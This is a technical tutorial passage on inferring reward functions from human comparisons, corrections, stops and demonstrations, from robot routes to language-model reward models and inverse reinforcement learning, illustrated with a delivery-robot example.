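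People can often say that one option is much better than another, which we can write as a margin, r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂) ≥ δ, with δ > 0. A margin excludes the reward function that scores everything the same, which plain inequalities never do. But it restricts the trade-offs between features only if the scale is fixed, because otherwise any weights that score ξ₁ above ξ₂ can be scaled up until they satisfy it. If we fix the scale by setting m = 1, "detour beats across by at least two moves" gives c ≥ 2.

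Comparing the strength of two preferences avoids the question of units. If the person prefers edge to stay more strongly than detour to across, then

d − c − 7m ≥ 3c − 4m, or d ≥ 4c + 3m.

This is true of the person's weights (12 against 11), and no ranking of the four routes implies it. Adding it to the full ranking reduces the region from 22 to 15 percent. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning from preference strength, builds on the Plackett–Luce model. Preferring a to b with strength s is the same as preferring b to a with strength −s, so strengths have a natural zero, although the rewards behind them are still known only up to an added constant.

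### What people compare

So far the person has compared complete routes. Often people see short clips instead, and then it is less obvious what they are comparing. The standard assumption is that they add up the reward collected within each clip, its partial return, so that the constraint is still r(ξ₁) ≥ r(ξ₂). Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. This is the shortfall that Metz and colleagues tried for simulated ratings, with an optimal policy as the expert. Without discounting, and if every action has a predictable result,

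shortfall(ξ) = V\*(start) − (r(ξ) + V\*(end)),

where V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s. The constraint is shortfall(ξ₁) ≤ shortfall(ξ₂). Knox and colleagues call the shortfall the clip's regret.

The clearest example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so its partial return is lower, yet most people would surely prefer it.

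The delivery robot can produce the same disagreement. In one clip, it makes two moves from the start along the edge, one of them onto the carpet. In the other, it steps away from the start on bare floor and then steps back.

| Clip | Partial return | Best return from where it ends | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| sets off along the edge | −4 | 7 | 4 − (−4 + 7) = 1 |
| steps away and back | −2 | 4 | 4 − (−2 + 4) = 2 |

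A person who wants the parcel delivered will probably prefer the first clip. If this preference compares partial returns, it implies −c − 2m ≥ −2m, or c ≤ 0, which excludes the true weights and nearly all of the rectangle. If it compares regret, it implies that setting off along the edge wastes less than stepping away and back. Wherever detour is the best route from the start, this gives c ≤ 3m, which is true.

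The number of moves cancels in the partial-return constraint, as it does for any two clips of equal length, so the algorithm can't learn from comparisons of such clips that moves are bad. More generally, Knox and colleagues point out that these comparisons can't rule out a constant bonus per step, which can reward the robot for delaying the delivery, as it did with the software ratings. The bonus is harmless in tasks of fixed length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why researchers so often fix the length of their tasks. The shortfall does depend on the bonus, because V\* changes with it.

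The two readings coincide when results are predictable and both trajectories begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, so the constraints from complete routes in room one hold under both. When results depend on chance, Knox and colleagues replace the shortfall with the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, where Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Because this sum uses expected returns, buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

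The regret interpretation requires extra computation. V\* depends on the unknown weights and is a maximum over policies, so the constraint is generally not a half-space. Knox and colleagues approximated V\* by calculating expected features for a set of policies in advance and using the value of the best one under each candidate reward.

They also tested both readings on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards explained as dollar amounts: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties and bonuses for road surfaces, roadblocks and coins. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return, scoring 0.57 against 0.62 on a measure of prediction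 error where guessing scores 0.69. Neither predicted them well, since the regret model gave the answers people chose a probability of about 57 percent on (geometric) average, and the partial return model about 54 percent.

The difference between the regret and partial return models mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often, but both models always did with about 180 or more. The data gave the partial return model an advantage, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, the partial return model did worse than a random policy.

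An analyst may be able to train people to compare clips in the intended way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught some participants to calculate partial return and others to calculate regret, and each group's answers moved towards the measure it had learned. When participants trained on one game and then judged clips from another, only the partial-return training still had an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in a new game was too tiring. Rewording the question worked only in some settings. Better conformity didn't always lead to a better reward function, since the answers of people trained in partial return produced comparatively poor ones.

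If people compare clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they compare them by partial return, the algorithm learns an approximation of each step's optimal advantage instead of its reward. This happens because a clip's regret is minus the sum of its steps' optimal advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of treating the learned function as a reward.

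### Choosing the next comparison

Room one allows six comparisons, and they cut the rectangle very unequally.

| Question | Constraint if the person picks the first | Left after that answer | Left after the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge or stay? | d ≥ c + 7 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| across or stay? | d ≥ 3c + 4 | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| detour or stay? | d ≥ 8 | 60% | 40% |
| edge or across? | c ≥ 1.5 | 70% | 30% |
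| detour or across? | c ≥ 4/3 | 73% | 27% |
| detour or edge? | c ≥ 1 | 80% | 20% |

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question that removes the most volume from the set of candidate rewards. Because the answer isn't known in advance, they judge each question by its less helpful answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) states the rule as maximising the smaller of the two volumes the answers would remove.

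In room one, the rule first selects "edge or stay?", even though edge isn't the best route under any reward in the rectangle. The person picks edge. The next two questions are "edge or across?", which removes at least 35 percent of the remaining rewards, and "across or stay?", which removes at least 36 percent of those still left. These three answers leave the same 22 percent as the full ranking, so more comparisons in room one would rule out nothing further. Sadigh and colleagues avoid running out of questions by generating new trajectories that obey the system's dynamics. In a simulated driving task, their method converged on the right reward faster than methods without active selection or without trajectory generation.

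Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal when people answer probabilistically. The method rates a comparison of two identical trajectories as an optimal question. Every candidate reward gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the candidates' total weight. The algorithm counts this as removing half the volume, even though every candidate has lost the same share and nothing has been learned. In practice the optimiser usually picks other questions, but many of them offer options too similar for a person to choose between reliably, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

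Their replacement selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known).

If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If a question splits the candidates in half and the person can answer it with confidence, the second term is close to 0 and the gain is close to 1 bit. The questions can stop when no remaining question has enough gain to justify the effort of answering it.

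Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, testing both on 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. Adding an "about equal" button stops pairs of identical options from being optimal under volume removal, but information gain still learned faster in simulated tests.

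Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, return to hard constraints and calculate where to cut. The feasible set is a polytope, a region with flat sides, and each round goes as follows:

1. Find a centre of the polytope. The analytic centre is the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the distances to all the constraints, which keeps it away from every side.
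2. Take a plane through the centre. The direction perpendicular to it is the feature difference to ask about.
3. Invent two trajectories with this feature difference, scaled up until it is large enough to matter to the person.
4. Ask which is better, and keep the corresponding side.

With n weights, the method needs on the order of n·log(nR/ε) questions, where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the required precision. Using the volumetric centre instead gives the same bound but removes more volume per question, so Shi and Knox recommend it when answers are very hard to obtain.

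The invented trajectories don't have to be possible in any real room. To test whether c is above or below 2.5, we can ask whether the person would rather the robot crossed two carpet cells or made five extra moves. The person chooses the carpet because, to them, crossing two carpet cells is as bad as four extra moves, so we learn that c ≤ 2.5. If every question halves the range of one weight, six questions determine c to within a tenth of a move, and eight more do the same for d.

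The questions get harder as the region shrinks. If each question halves the range of c, the fifth carpet question has its cut at 65/32, so the person has to choose between 32 carpet cells and 65 extra moves, whose true costs are 64 and 65. This is the plate-reaching problem again, and Shi and Knox offer theory without experiments, so we don't know how people would cope. They rightly point out that their constraints can never conflict, since a cut through the interior leaves part of the region on each side. But that also means a mistaken click can't be detected through a contradiction.

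### Reward models for language models

The largest use of comparisons is in training language models. An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. Each answer usually counts as a single action, so the partial-return and regret readings give the same preferences, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the canonical way to train a reward model on such data. It is the Boltzmann model with two options, and training minimises

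loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This loss is a soft form of the constraint r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻). It is 2.13 when the reward model puts the two answers in the wrong order with a gap of 2, 0.69 when their rewards are equal, and 0.13 when the order is right with a gap of 2. If we multiply the gap by β, divide the loss by β and let β grow, the loss approaches max(0, r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), the amount by which the reward model violates the constraint.

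The loss also determines which pairs affect training most. Pairs that the reward function puts in the wrong order have the largest gradients. The weighting factor is 0.88 for a gap of 2 in the wrong direction, 0.5 for equal rewards and 0.12 for a gap of 2 in the right direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the gradient as largest when the two rewards are similar, which is true only among pairs in the right order.

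The basic model does not account for ties, a limitation listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Knox and colleagues count a tie as half a preference each way, so the loss is smallest when the returns are equal. This is a soft version of the earlier equality c = m. The guide also lists a margin loss, which requires a minimum reward gap between the preferred answer and the other one.

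The hard inequality discards the information in annotators' disagreement. If 88 percent prefer the first answer, the best-fitting reward gap is 2. If everyone always agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the data don't limit its size. The gaps must also be additive. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C 73 percent of the time each, both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, which means they must prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. A reward can meet this condition and still be wrong, because a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers can meet it too.

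How much the gaps between rewards matter depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, and they propose training ordinary classifiers instead of Bradley-Terry models. The order is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but an algorithm that maximises average reward also needs the sizes of the gaps, because it must weigh a small gain on one answer against a large loss on another.

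Even exact reward gaps between answers to the same prompt do not determine how rewards compare between prompts. Suppose we add a number k(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward r(x, y). *Poolwise* (2026) explains that the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt stay the same, because both answers in every pair shift by the same amount. The delivery robot's formula does not allow such shifts, because the same three weights apply in every room, but a neural network can easily represent a different constant for each prompt.

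The constant doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt is best, but it matters when comparing scores across prompts, for example to keep only the answers above some threshold. Subtracting a running mean from the rewards, another remedy in the guide to agentic AI, removes one overall shift but leaves the differences between prompts. *Poolwise* points out that training on ratings constrains these differences by pulling each prompt's constant towards the average rating of its answers. If raters gave full marks to the best option available, the constants would reflect that habit.

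## Corrections and stops

A correction is a comparison in which the person supplies one of the two trajectories by changing the robot's planned route ξ to ξ′. Metz and colleagues' weak encoding requires only r(ξ′) ≥ r(ξ), while Jeon and colleagues' strong encoding also compares ξ′ with every other correction the person could have made.

Suppose the robot plans to take the across route and the person redirects it along the edge. The weak encoding gives 2c ≥ 3m, which is true and leaves 70 percent of the rectangle. If the person could also have redirected the robot to the detour, the strong encoding adds r(edge) ≥ r(detour), or c ≤ m. No weights with m > 0 satisfy both inequalities, so the strong encoding rules out the whole rectangle. Yet the person behaved sensibly. They replaced a route worth 2 with one worth 3 and made no further correction.

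### Partial improvements

Coactive learning assumes only that people make a proposed trajectory somewhat better. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied it to two robots doing household and supermarket tasks. A person could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list, move the robot's arm by hand at one point of its path, or drag that point on a screen.

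They measure how good a correction is by the fraction α of the possible improvement that it achieves:

r(ξ′) − r(ξ) ≥ α·(r(ξ\*) − r(ξ)) − slack,

where ξ\* is the best trajectory available. The inequality only has to hold on average, and the slack covers corrections that fall short of it. Their learning algorithm doesn't need to know α or the slack, which appear only in the analysis of how fast it learns. After T corrections, the bound on average regret is proportional to

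1/(α√T) + (average slack)/α.

If corrections achieve half as much, the robot needs four times as many to reduce the first term to the same level. The second term doesn't shrink with more data if people keep making the same mistake.

We can also turn α into a constraint by requiring the inequality to hold with every available trajectory in place of ξ\*. With no slack, α = 1 is the strong encoding, and α close to 0 is the weak one. The change from across to edge achieves half of the possible improvement, from 2 to 3 when 4 was available. Setting α = ½ gives c ≥ 2m and d + c ≥ 10m, which leaves 40.5 percent of the rectangle. The true weights are exactly on the boundary, so any higher α excludes them.

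Jain and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that treats every correction as the best possible trajectory. That algorithm ranked trajectories much less accurately, which they attribute to the contradictory examples it accumulated. It also used a different training method, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

Effort is one reason why people stop short of the best trajectory. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, which extends a 2017 conference paper led by Bajcsy, assume that a person pushing a robot approximately maximises

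r(ξ′) − λ·‖ξ′ − ξ‖²,

the reward minus a penalty for how far they have to move the trajectory. This can rescue the strong encoding. Suppose that redirecting the robot to the edge costs the person as much as half a move, and redirecting it to the detour costs as much as two moves. Among the routes that deliver, choosing edge then implies c ≥ 1.75m and c ≤ 2.5m. These inequalities keep the true weights and pin down c far better than the weak encoding does. But the analyst has to know the effort. If the detour had cost the person only half a move more than the edge, the upper limit would be c ≤ 1.5m, which is false.

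Metz and colleagues simulated corrections by restarting several expert policies from the first state of a segment, selecting the run with the highest return, and keeping it only if it beat the original. This made the weak constraint true by construction. It also made the corrections close to demonstrations rather than small repairs, and the weak constraint captures little of what a near-expert run could reveal.

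### From a push to a trajectory

A push happens at one moment, so the analyst has to work out which trajectory the person wanted. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, bend the path ahead of the robot.

1. Write the next stretch of the planned path as a list of waypoints, equally spaced in time. The new path will take the same total time.
2. Predict the person's force F along this stretch. The simplest guess is that they would keep pushing as they are pushing now.
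3. Fix the first two and last two waypoints, so that the new stretch joins the rest of the path at the right position and speed and the person feels no jolt.
4. Choose the shifts V of the remaining waypoints to minimise −F·V + (1/2a)·VᵀRV. The first term favours moving the path in the direction of the push. The second penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because natural human reaching movements keep jerk low. The constant a sets the balance between the two.

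The solution is a smooth bulge with a fixed shape H:

new path = old path + μ·δ·H·f,

where f is the force of the push, δ is the time between waypoints, and μ sets how far a given push moves the path. A large μ gives the person more control, and a μ near zero makes the robot hard to redirect.

Losey and colleagues use a similar formula to learn rewards:

ξ′ = ξ + μ·A⁻¹·U.

Here U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other moments. The matrix A determines how the push spreads to the rest of the trajectory. The endpoints stay fixed.

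Suppose a hallway has a strip of carpet one cell wide. The robot plans to drive straight along it through five waypoints, one cell apart, and the middle three are on the carpet. A push at the middle waypoint moves it two cells sideways. If A penalises differences between the shifts of neighbouring waypoints, the five waypoints move by 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 cells. This path avoids the carpet and is about 5.7 cells long instead of 4. If each cell of distance counts as one move, the weak constraint is 3c ≥ 1.7m.

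If A is the identity matrix, the same push moves only the middle waypoint. The path still crosses two carpet cells and is about 6.5 cells long, so the constraint becomes c ≥ 2.5m. The true weights satisfy 3c ≥ 1.7m but not c ≥ 2.5m. A poor guess about how the push spreads can turn correct feedback into a false constraint. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) lists several ways to obtain A: designing it by hand, solving an optimisation problem, or learning it from human data.

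Losey and colleagues don't impose the weak constraint as a hard one. After each push, they update the weights by

w ← w + a·(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)),

where a is now the step size. If the intended trajectory has more of some feature than the planned one, the weight of that feature goes up. Jain and colleagues use the same update with a step size of 1. The robot then plans again with the new weights, so a push that moves it closer to one table also affects how it passes the next table.

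Ten people tested this on a robot arm carrying a cup and compared it with a standard controller, which gives way to a push and then returns to its original path. They pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and rated its understanding of the task 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the standard controller. They didn't find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the true reward and shown participants the motion to aim for, so the study tests whether people can convey a given goal by pushing, but not how they push when they have goals of their own.

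### Accidental changes

People rarely change only the feature they care about, particularly when they push a robot arm with many joints. Someone who pulls a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup.

The delivery robot shows how this can produce a false constraint. The person wants to move the robot from across to edge but pushes too hard, and the resulting route has one carpet cell and nine moves instead of seven. The weak encoding gives 2c ≥ 5m, which excludes the true weights. Under those weights, the new route is worth 1 and across was worth 2, so the person accidentally made the route worse. The update rule does no better. It raises c by two steps and lowers m by five, so the robot mostly learns to penalize moves less.

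Losey and colleagues propose updating only one weight per push, that of the feature that changed the most. They first put all features on a comparable scale, and the choice of scale can determine which weight is updated. In raw counts, the push changed moves more than carpet cells (five against two), so the robot would lower m and learn nothing about the carpet. If we divide by the largest values in room one, 8 moves and 3 carpet cells, the carpet count changed slightly more (0.67 against 0.63), and the robot correctly raises c.

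Updating one weight also discards information. A push that concerns only the carpet becomes the hard constraint c ≥ 0, which is true but removes nothing from the rectangle. Even an accurate correction to edge would no longer show how many moves a carpet cell is worth.

In simulations of a clumsy person who tended to pull the robot towards their own body, updating one weight at a time reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. A study with twelve people had mixed results. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both the cup's angle and its height above the table, one-at-a-time updates led to a better final reward. When only the height weight was wrong, these updates protected the angle weight but left the robot with a worse height weight. In both tasks, participants using this method less often taught the robot the opposite of what they meant, but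 they didn't push any less.

A person can also correct a robot by changing the scene, an option that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds to ordinary pushes. If someone rolls up the carpet before the robot drives across, a natural weak constraint compares the same route with and without the carpet. The terms for the moves cancel, which leaves c ≥ 0. Editing the scene could therefore isolate a feature much more cleanly than a push, though it gives no information about trade-offs when only one feature changes.

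### Edited text

People who use a language model to draft emails or code often rewrite part of the answer before using it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from these edits. Suppose the model answers a request x with y, and the user changes y to y′.

| Interpretation | What the algorithm learns | Main assumption |
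|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | to write y′ | the user finished improving the answer |
| Comparison | r(x, y′) ≥ r(x, y) | the user improved the answer |
| Cost | r(x, y) = −(amount of editing) | more editing means a worse answer |

The first two correspond to the strong and weak encodings of a correction. Misra and colleagues point out that users may only partly improve an answer, so imitating y′ can teach the model to write mediocre text. The comparison is still valid even then.

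The cost interpretation treats the edit as a rating. Misra and colleagues count the small pieces of text the user inserts, deletes or replaces. Like other ratings, this count can misrepresent the quality of the draft. An invitation with the wrong day is useless, but correcting it takes only a tiny edit. Deleting a harmless closing paragraph counts as a large edit even if the rest of the invitation was good.

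An unedited answer also means something different under each interpretation. As a demonstration it is perfect, and as a cost it is zero, but as a comparison it gives only r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y), which is always true and so adds no constraint. The comparison is the safest interpretation if users sometimes send a draft without reading it.

To justify learning from comparisons, Misra and colleagues assume a balance between edits in opposite directions. Write q(y′ | x, y) for the probability that a user changes y to y′, and π\* for the model that best combines low editing costs with staying close to the original model. The assumption is

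q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x).

If the ideal model would write y′ three times as often as y, users must change y to y′ three times as often as they change y′ to y. Edited pairs then follow the Bradley–Terry model, and an answer's reward is proportional to the negative of its expected editing cost. Differences in effort could easily upset this balance. Deleting a paragraph takes a second but writing one takes minutes, so users may often cut a paragraph they would never have bothered to add, even if they slightly prefer the version with it.

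Since each interpretation can fail, Misra and colleagues train a separate model for each, and another that combines demonstrations and comparisons. During deployment, an algorithm tries all the models and increasingly selects those whose answers need the least editing. In two writing tasks, this did better than relying on a single interpretation. The users were simulated, so the results don't show how real people edit.

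### The stop constraint

A stop compares the route the robot was going to take with the halted trajectory, in which it stands still for the time that remains. Larian and colleagues use the constraint

r(halted trajectory) ≥ r(full trajectory).

Everything before the stop cancels, so the constraint requires only that standing still be at least as good as continuing the route.

Suppose the person stops across after two moves and one carpet cell. The robot has not delivered the parcel, so the halted trajectory has a return of −c − 2m. The constraint is

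−c − 2m ≥ d − 3c − 4m, or d ≤ 2c + 2m.

The true weights violate this constraint, because the reward of 12 for the delivery is greater than the combined penalty of 6 for the two moves and two carpet cells ahead. Continuing was worth 12 − 4 − 2 = 6 and standing still is worth 0, so the stop was a mistake under the true weights.

With m = 1, the constraint leaves 35 percent of the rectangle. For almost nine tenths of the remaining rewards, the best choice in room one is not to deliver at all, even though the person only wanted the robot to stay off the carpet. The error can also distort what the robot learns from correct feedback, such as a demonstration.

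A person might well have stopped the robot to send it another way. If so, the halted trajectory is the wrong grounding. Suppose the person expected it to finish the trip over bare floor in five more moves. The complete route then has one carpet cell and seven moves, the same features as edge, and the constraint is 2c ≥ 3m, which is true.

| What the stop stands for | Constraint | True weights allowed? |
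|---|---|---|
| Standing still | d ≤ 2c + 2m | no |
| Standing still, with a cost for each step spent on carpet | d ≤ 2m | no |
| Finishing over bare floor in five moves | 2c ≥ 3m | yes |
| Something unrelated to the reward | none | yes |

The second row shows that standing still isn't always neutral. If the robot stops on the carpet and the carpet feature counts time instead of cells entered, the halted trajectory has the same carpet count as the full one. The carpet feature then cancels out of the constraint, even though the carpet may be the reason for the stop. Stopping isn't a safe default for a car on a motorway either.

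If a person lets the robot continue for a while before stopping it, that doesn't necessarily mean they approved of the full route until then. In the example, suppose the first move was onto bare floor and the person stopped the robot one move later. If not stopping it after the first move counted as approval, then r(across) ≥ −m, while the later stop means −c − 2m ≥ r(across). Together these require c ≤ −m, so the person would have to enjoy seeing the robot on the carpet. A person who knew the whole route in advance and wanted to prevent it would have stopped the robot at once, but real people often find out where a robot is going only by watching it.

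Jeon and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could learn more from a stop by considering the kinds of feedback the person didn't give. Someone who presses the button when they could have steered the robot presumably thinks that stopping is more appropriate. The simplest version of this inference adds the constraint that the halted trajectory is at least as good as finishing over bare floor, or d ≤ 5m, which is even further from the truth in our example. The inference is reasonable only if steering was as easy as stopping, and pressing a button is usually much quicker.

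### Stops for other reasons

People also stop robots because the phone rings, a child runs into the room, or the motor is too loud during a conversation. They may press the stop button by mistake or to check that it works. None of these stops is evidence that the robot's route was bad. Pushes are ambiguous too, since people bump into robots by accident. Losey and O'Malley derive their deformation assuming that the person intends every push and that the robot's sensors pick up no other force.

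Some of these reasons involve features missing from the reward formula. If someone stops the delivery robot because it is about to hit a child, the stop concerns the reward, but the formula has no term for children. The algorithm can only fit the stop by adjusting its three weights, so it gives less importance to the parcel or more to carpet and moves. Recording the reason for a stop, or at least who was in the room, would help the analyst decide whether to use the stop.

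When the reason is unknown, a probabilistic model can allow for unrelated stops. Let p be the chance that something unrelated makes the person stop the robot during a given route. Then

P(stop | r) = p + (1 − p)·P_B(stop | r),

where P_B is the probability from the Boltzmann model. Under the true weights, carrying on is better by 6, so at β = 1 the Boltzmann model gives the stop a probability of only about 0.25 percent. A reward under which carrying on would be disastrous gives it a probability near 100 percent. With p = 0, this single stop therefore makes the disastrous reward about 400 times more likely relative to the true one. With p = 5 percent, the factor falls to about 19, which a few ordinary comparisons could outweigh.

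## Demonstrations

A person who performs the task chooses from everything they could have done, so their demonstration should be at least as good as every alternative. If the person drives the robot along the detour in room one, we get three constraints:

- detour over across: 3c ≥ 4m
- detour over edge: c ≥ m
- detour over stay: d ≥ 8m

With m = 1, they leave the same 44 percent of the rectangle as comparing detour with across and detour with stay. But comparisons narrow the rectangle this much only if the analyst asks about the right pairs. A demonstration requires the person to find the best route without help and be able to drive it.

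### Alternatives from the same start

The alternatives must start where the demonstration started. Metz and colleagues write the constraint as r(ξ_D) ≥ r(ξ) for every trajectory ξ, which is too strong if taken literally. The second half of the detour is also a trajectory, which starts four moves from the destination and has a return of d − 4m. The constraint would then require d − 8m ≥ d − 4m, or m ≤ 0, even though the person never had the option of starting halfway. Larian and colleagues count only alternatives with the same initial state, which fits the idea of a choice set.

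The starting point mattered in the experiments of Metz and colleagues, where simulated experts took over from saved states, some of them so bad that an expert could recover but not earn a high return. In training, the researchers treated each demonstration as preferred to clips of random behaviour instead of imposing the full formula. Random clips worked better for this comparison than other suboptimal behaviour. Most of these preferences are probably true, but a random clip with a lucky start could have a higher return than an expert's clip with a bad one.

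Demonstrations from several starting points are very useful if we compare each one only with alternatives from the same starting point. Suppose the person also starts the robot from a second spot, where it can deliver in three moves over two carpet cells or in eight moves over bare floor. The person drives it over the carpet. This gives 2c + 3m ≤ 8m, or c ≤ 2.5m, an upper limit on c that the detour demonstration could not give. Together the two demonstrations leave 14 percent of the rectangle. Under the literal formula, each demonstration would have to be at least as good as the other, which forces c = 2.5m and excludes the true weights.

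Chance can also turn a sensible demonstration into a false constraint. Suppose room one has a door that is open 80 percent of the time. The trip takes four moves over bare floor if the door is open, and ten if the robot tries the door and finds it closed. Trying the door is a good decision because it takes 5.2 moves on average, while the detour takes 8. But if the door is closed, the demonstrated trajectory takes ten moves, and requiring its return to be at least as high as the detour's again gives m ≤ 0. So when results depend on chance, we should compare the expected return of the person's policy with the expected returns of other policies.

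### One inequality per state and action

Even a small room allows infinitely many alternatives, because a robot can wander for any number of moves before it delivers. There are finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, but a 20-by-20 grid with five actions still has about 10²⁸⁰ of them. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, defines optimality by comparing a policy with every other policy.

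*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed that a much shorter list of constraints describes exactly the same rewards. The list covers only single deviations, where the robot takes a different action once and then goes back to following the policy π. This is enough because any other plan can be turned into π by undoing its deviations one at a time, starting with the last. If no single deviation from π is ever an improvement, each step leaves the plan at least as good as before, so π is at least as good as the original plan.

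Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts the derivation from the rule that an optimal policy picks the action with the highest value in every state. In full, it goes as follows:

1. Let the reward R(s) depend only on the state. The value of taking action a in state s and then following π is Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V^π(s′). The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′.
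2. For π to be optimal, its own action must have at least as high a value as any other action a. R(s) appears on both sides and γ is a positive factor, so both drop out. Only the expected value of the next state matters.
3. Write P_a for the matrix whose row s contains the next-state probabilities after action a, and P_π for the same matrix when the robot follows π. The inequalities for all states become P_π V^π ≥ P_a V^π.
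4. The values satisfy V^π = R + γP_π V^π. Solving for V^π gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

The result is the Ng–Russell condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R is a list of unknown rewards, one per state. If we know the policy and the transition probabilities, we know everything that multiplies R, so each row is a linear inequality. The 20-by-20 grid needs 1,600 inequalities, one for each of the four actions the policy doesn't take in each of the 400 states. As with the other inequalities so far, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all.

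A robot waiting between deliveries makes a small example. It can stand on the floor or on the carpet, and at every step it can choose where to be next. The policy is always to go to the floor, or stay there. With γ = 0.9, the floor has a value of 10R_F, because the robot collects R_F forever. The carpet has a value of R_C + 9R_F, because the robot collects R_C once and then returns to the floor. Every row of P_π − P_a subtracts the value of the carpet from the value of the floor, so the condition is

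10R_F − (R_C + 9R_F) ≥ 0, or R_F ≥ R_C.

The discount factor has disappeared, and the constraint is simply that the floor is at least as good as the carpet.

### Behavioural equivalence classes

With linear rewards, the unknowns are the weights w, and we can replace values with expected features. Let Φ^π(s, a) be the expected discounted features collected by taking action a in state s and then following π. Larian and colleagues use a definition from Brown and Niekum (2019), who call the feasible set of a policy its behavioural equivalence class:

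BEC(π) = {w : w·(Φ^π(s, π(s)) − Φ^π(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and action b}.

All weights in this set make π optimal, so we can't tell which of them a person has by watching them follow π. The set is another cone formed by intersecting half-spaces.

In the delivery example, suppose π takes the detour from the start. A single deviation is a first step towards the across route, onto bare floor. What this deviation reveals depends on how π continues from there:

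- If π then drives straight across, the deviation has the features of across, (1, −3, −4), and we get 3c ≥ 4m.
- If π turns back and takes the detour after all, the deviation only adds two moves, so we get m ≥ 0. The more useful inequality belongs to the next state, where π prefers nine moves over bare floor to three moves over three carpet cells. It gives 3c ≥ 6m, or c ≥ 2m.

A person who demonstrates the detour from the start never shows which of these policies they would follow. Larian and colleagues point out that demonstrations produce the whole equivalence class of π when they visit every state. If they visit fewer states, some inequalities are missing and the feasible set is larger.

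### The linear program

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, use a form that doesn't require an action for every state. It describes behaviour by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·Σ γʰ·P(s_h = s, a_h = a), with the sum over time steps h = 0, 1, 2, …

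The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Multiplying the expected return by the same factor gives the weighted average r·ρ = Σ r(s, a)·ρ(s, a), which is linear in the rewards.

Not every list of shares describes possible behaviour, because a robot can't spend time in a state without getting there. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s. For every state, the shares must satisfy

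Σ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·p₀(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·ρ(s′, a′).

The left side sums over actions to give the time spent in s. On the right, one term counts starting in s and the other counts arriving in s from any pair (s′, a′). Finding the best policy for a known reward means maximising r·ρ subject to these equations and ρ ≥ 0. This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are all linear in ρ.

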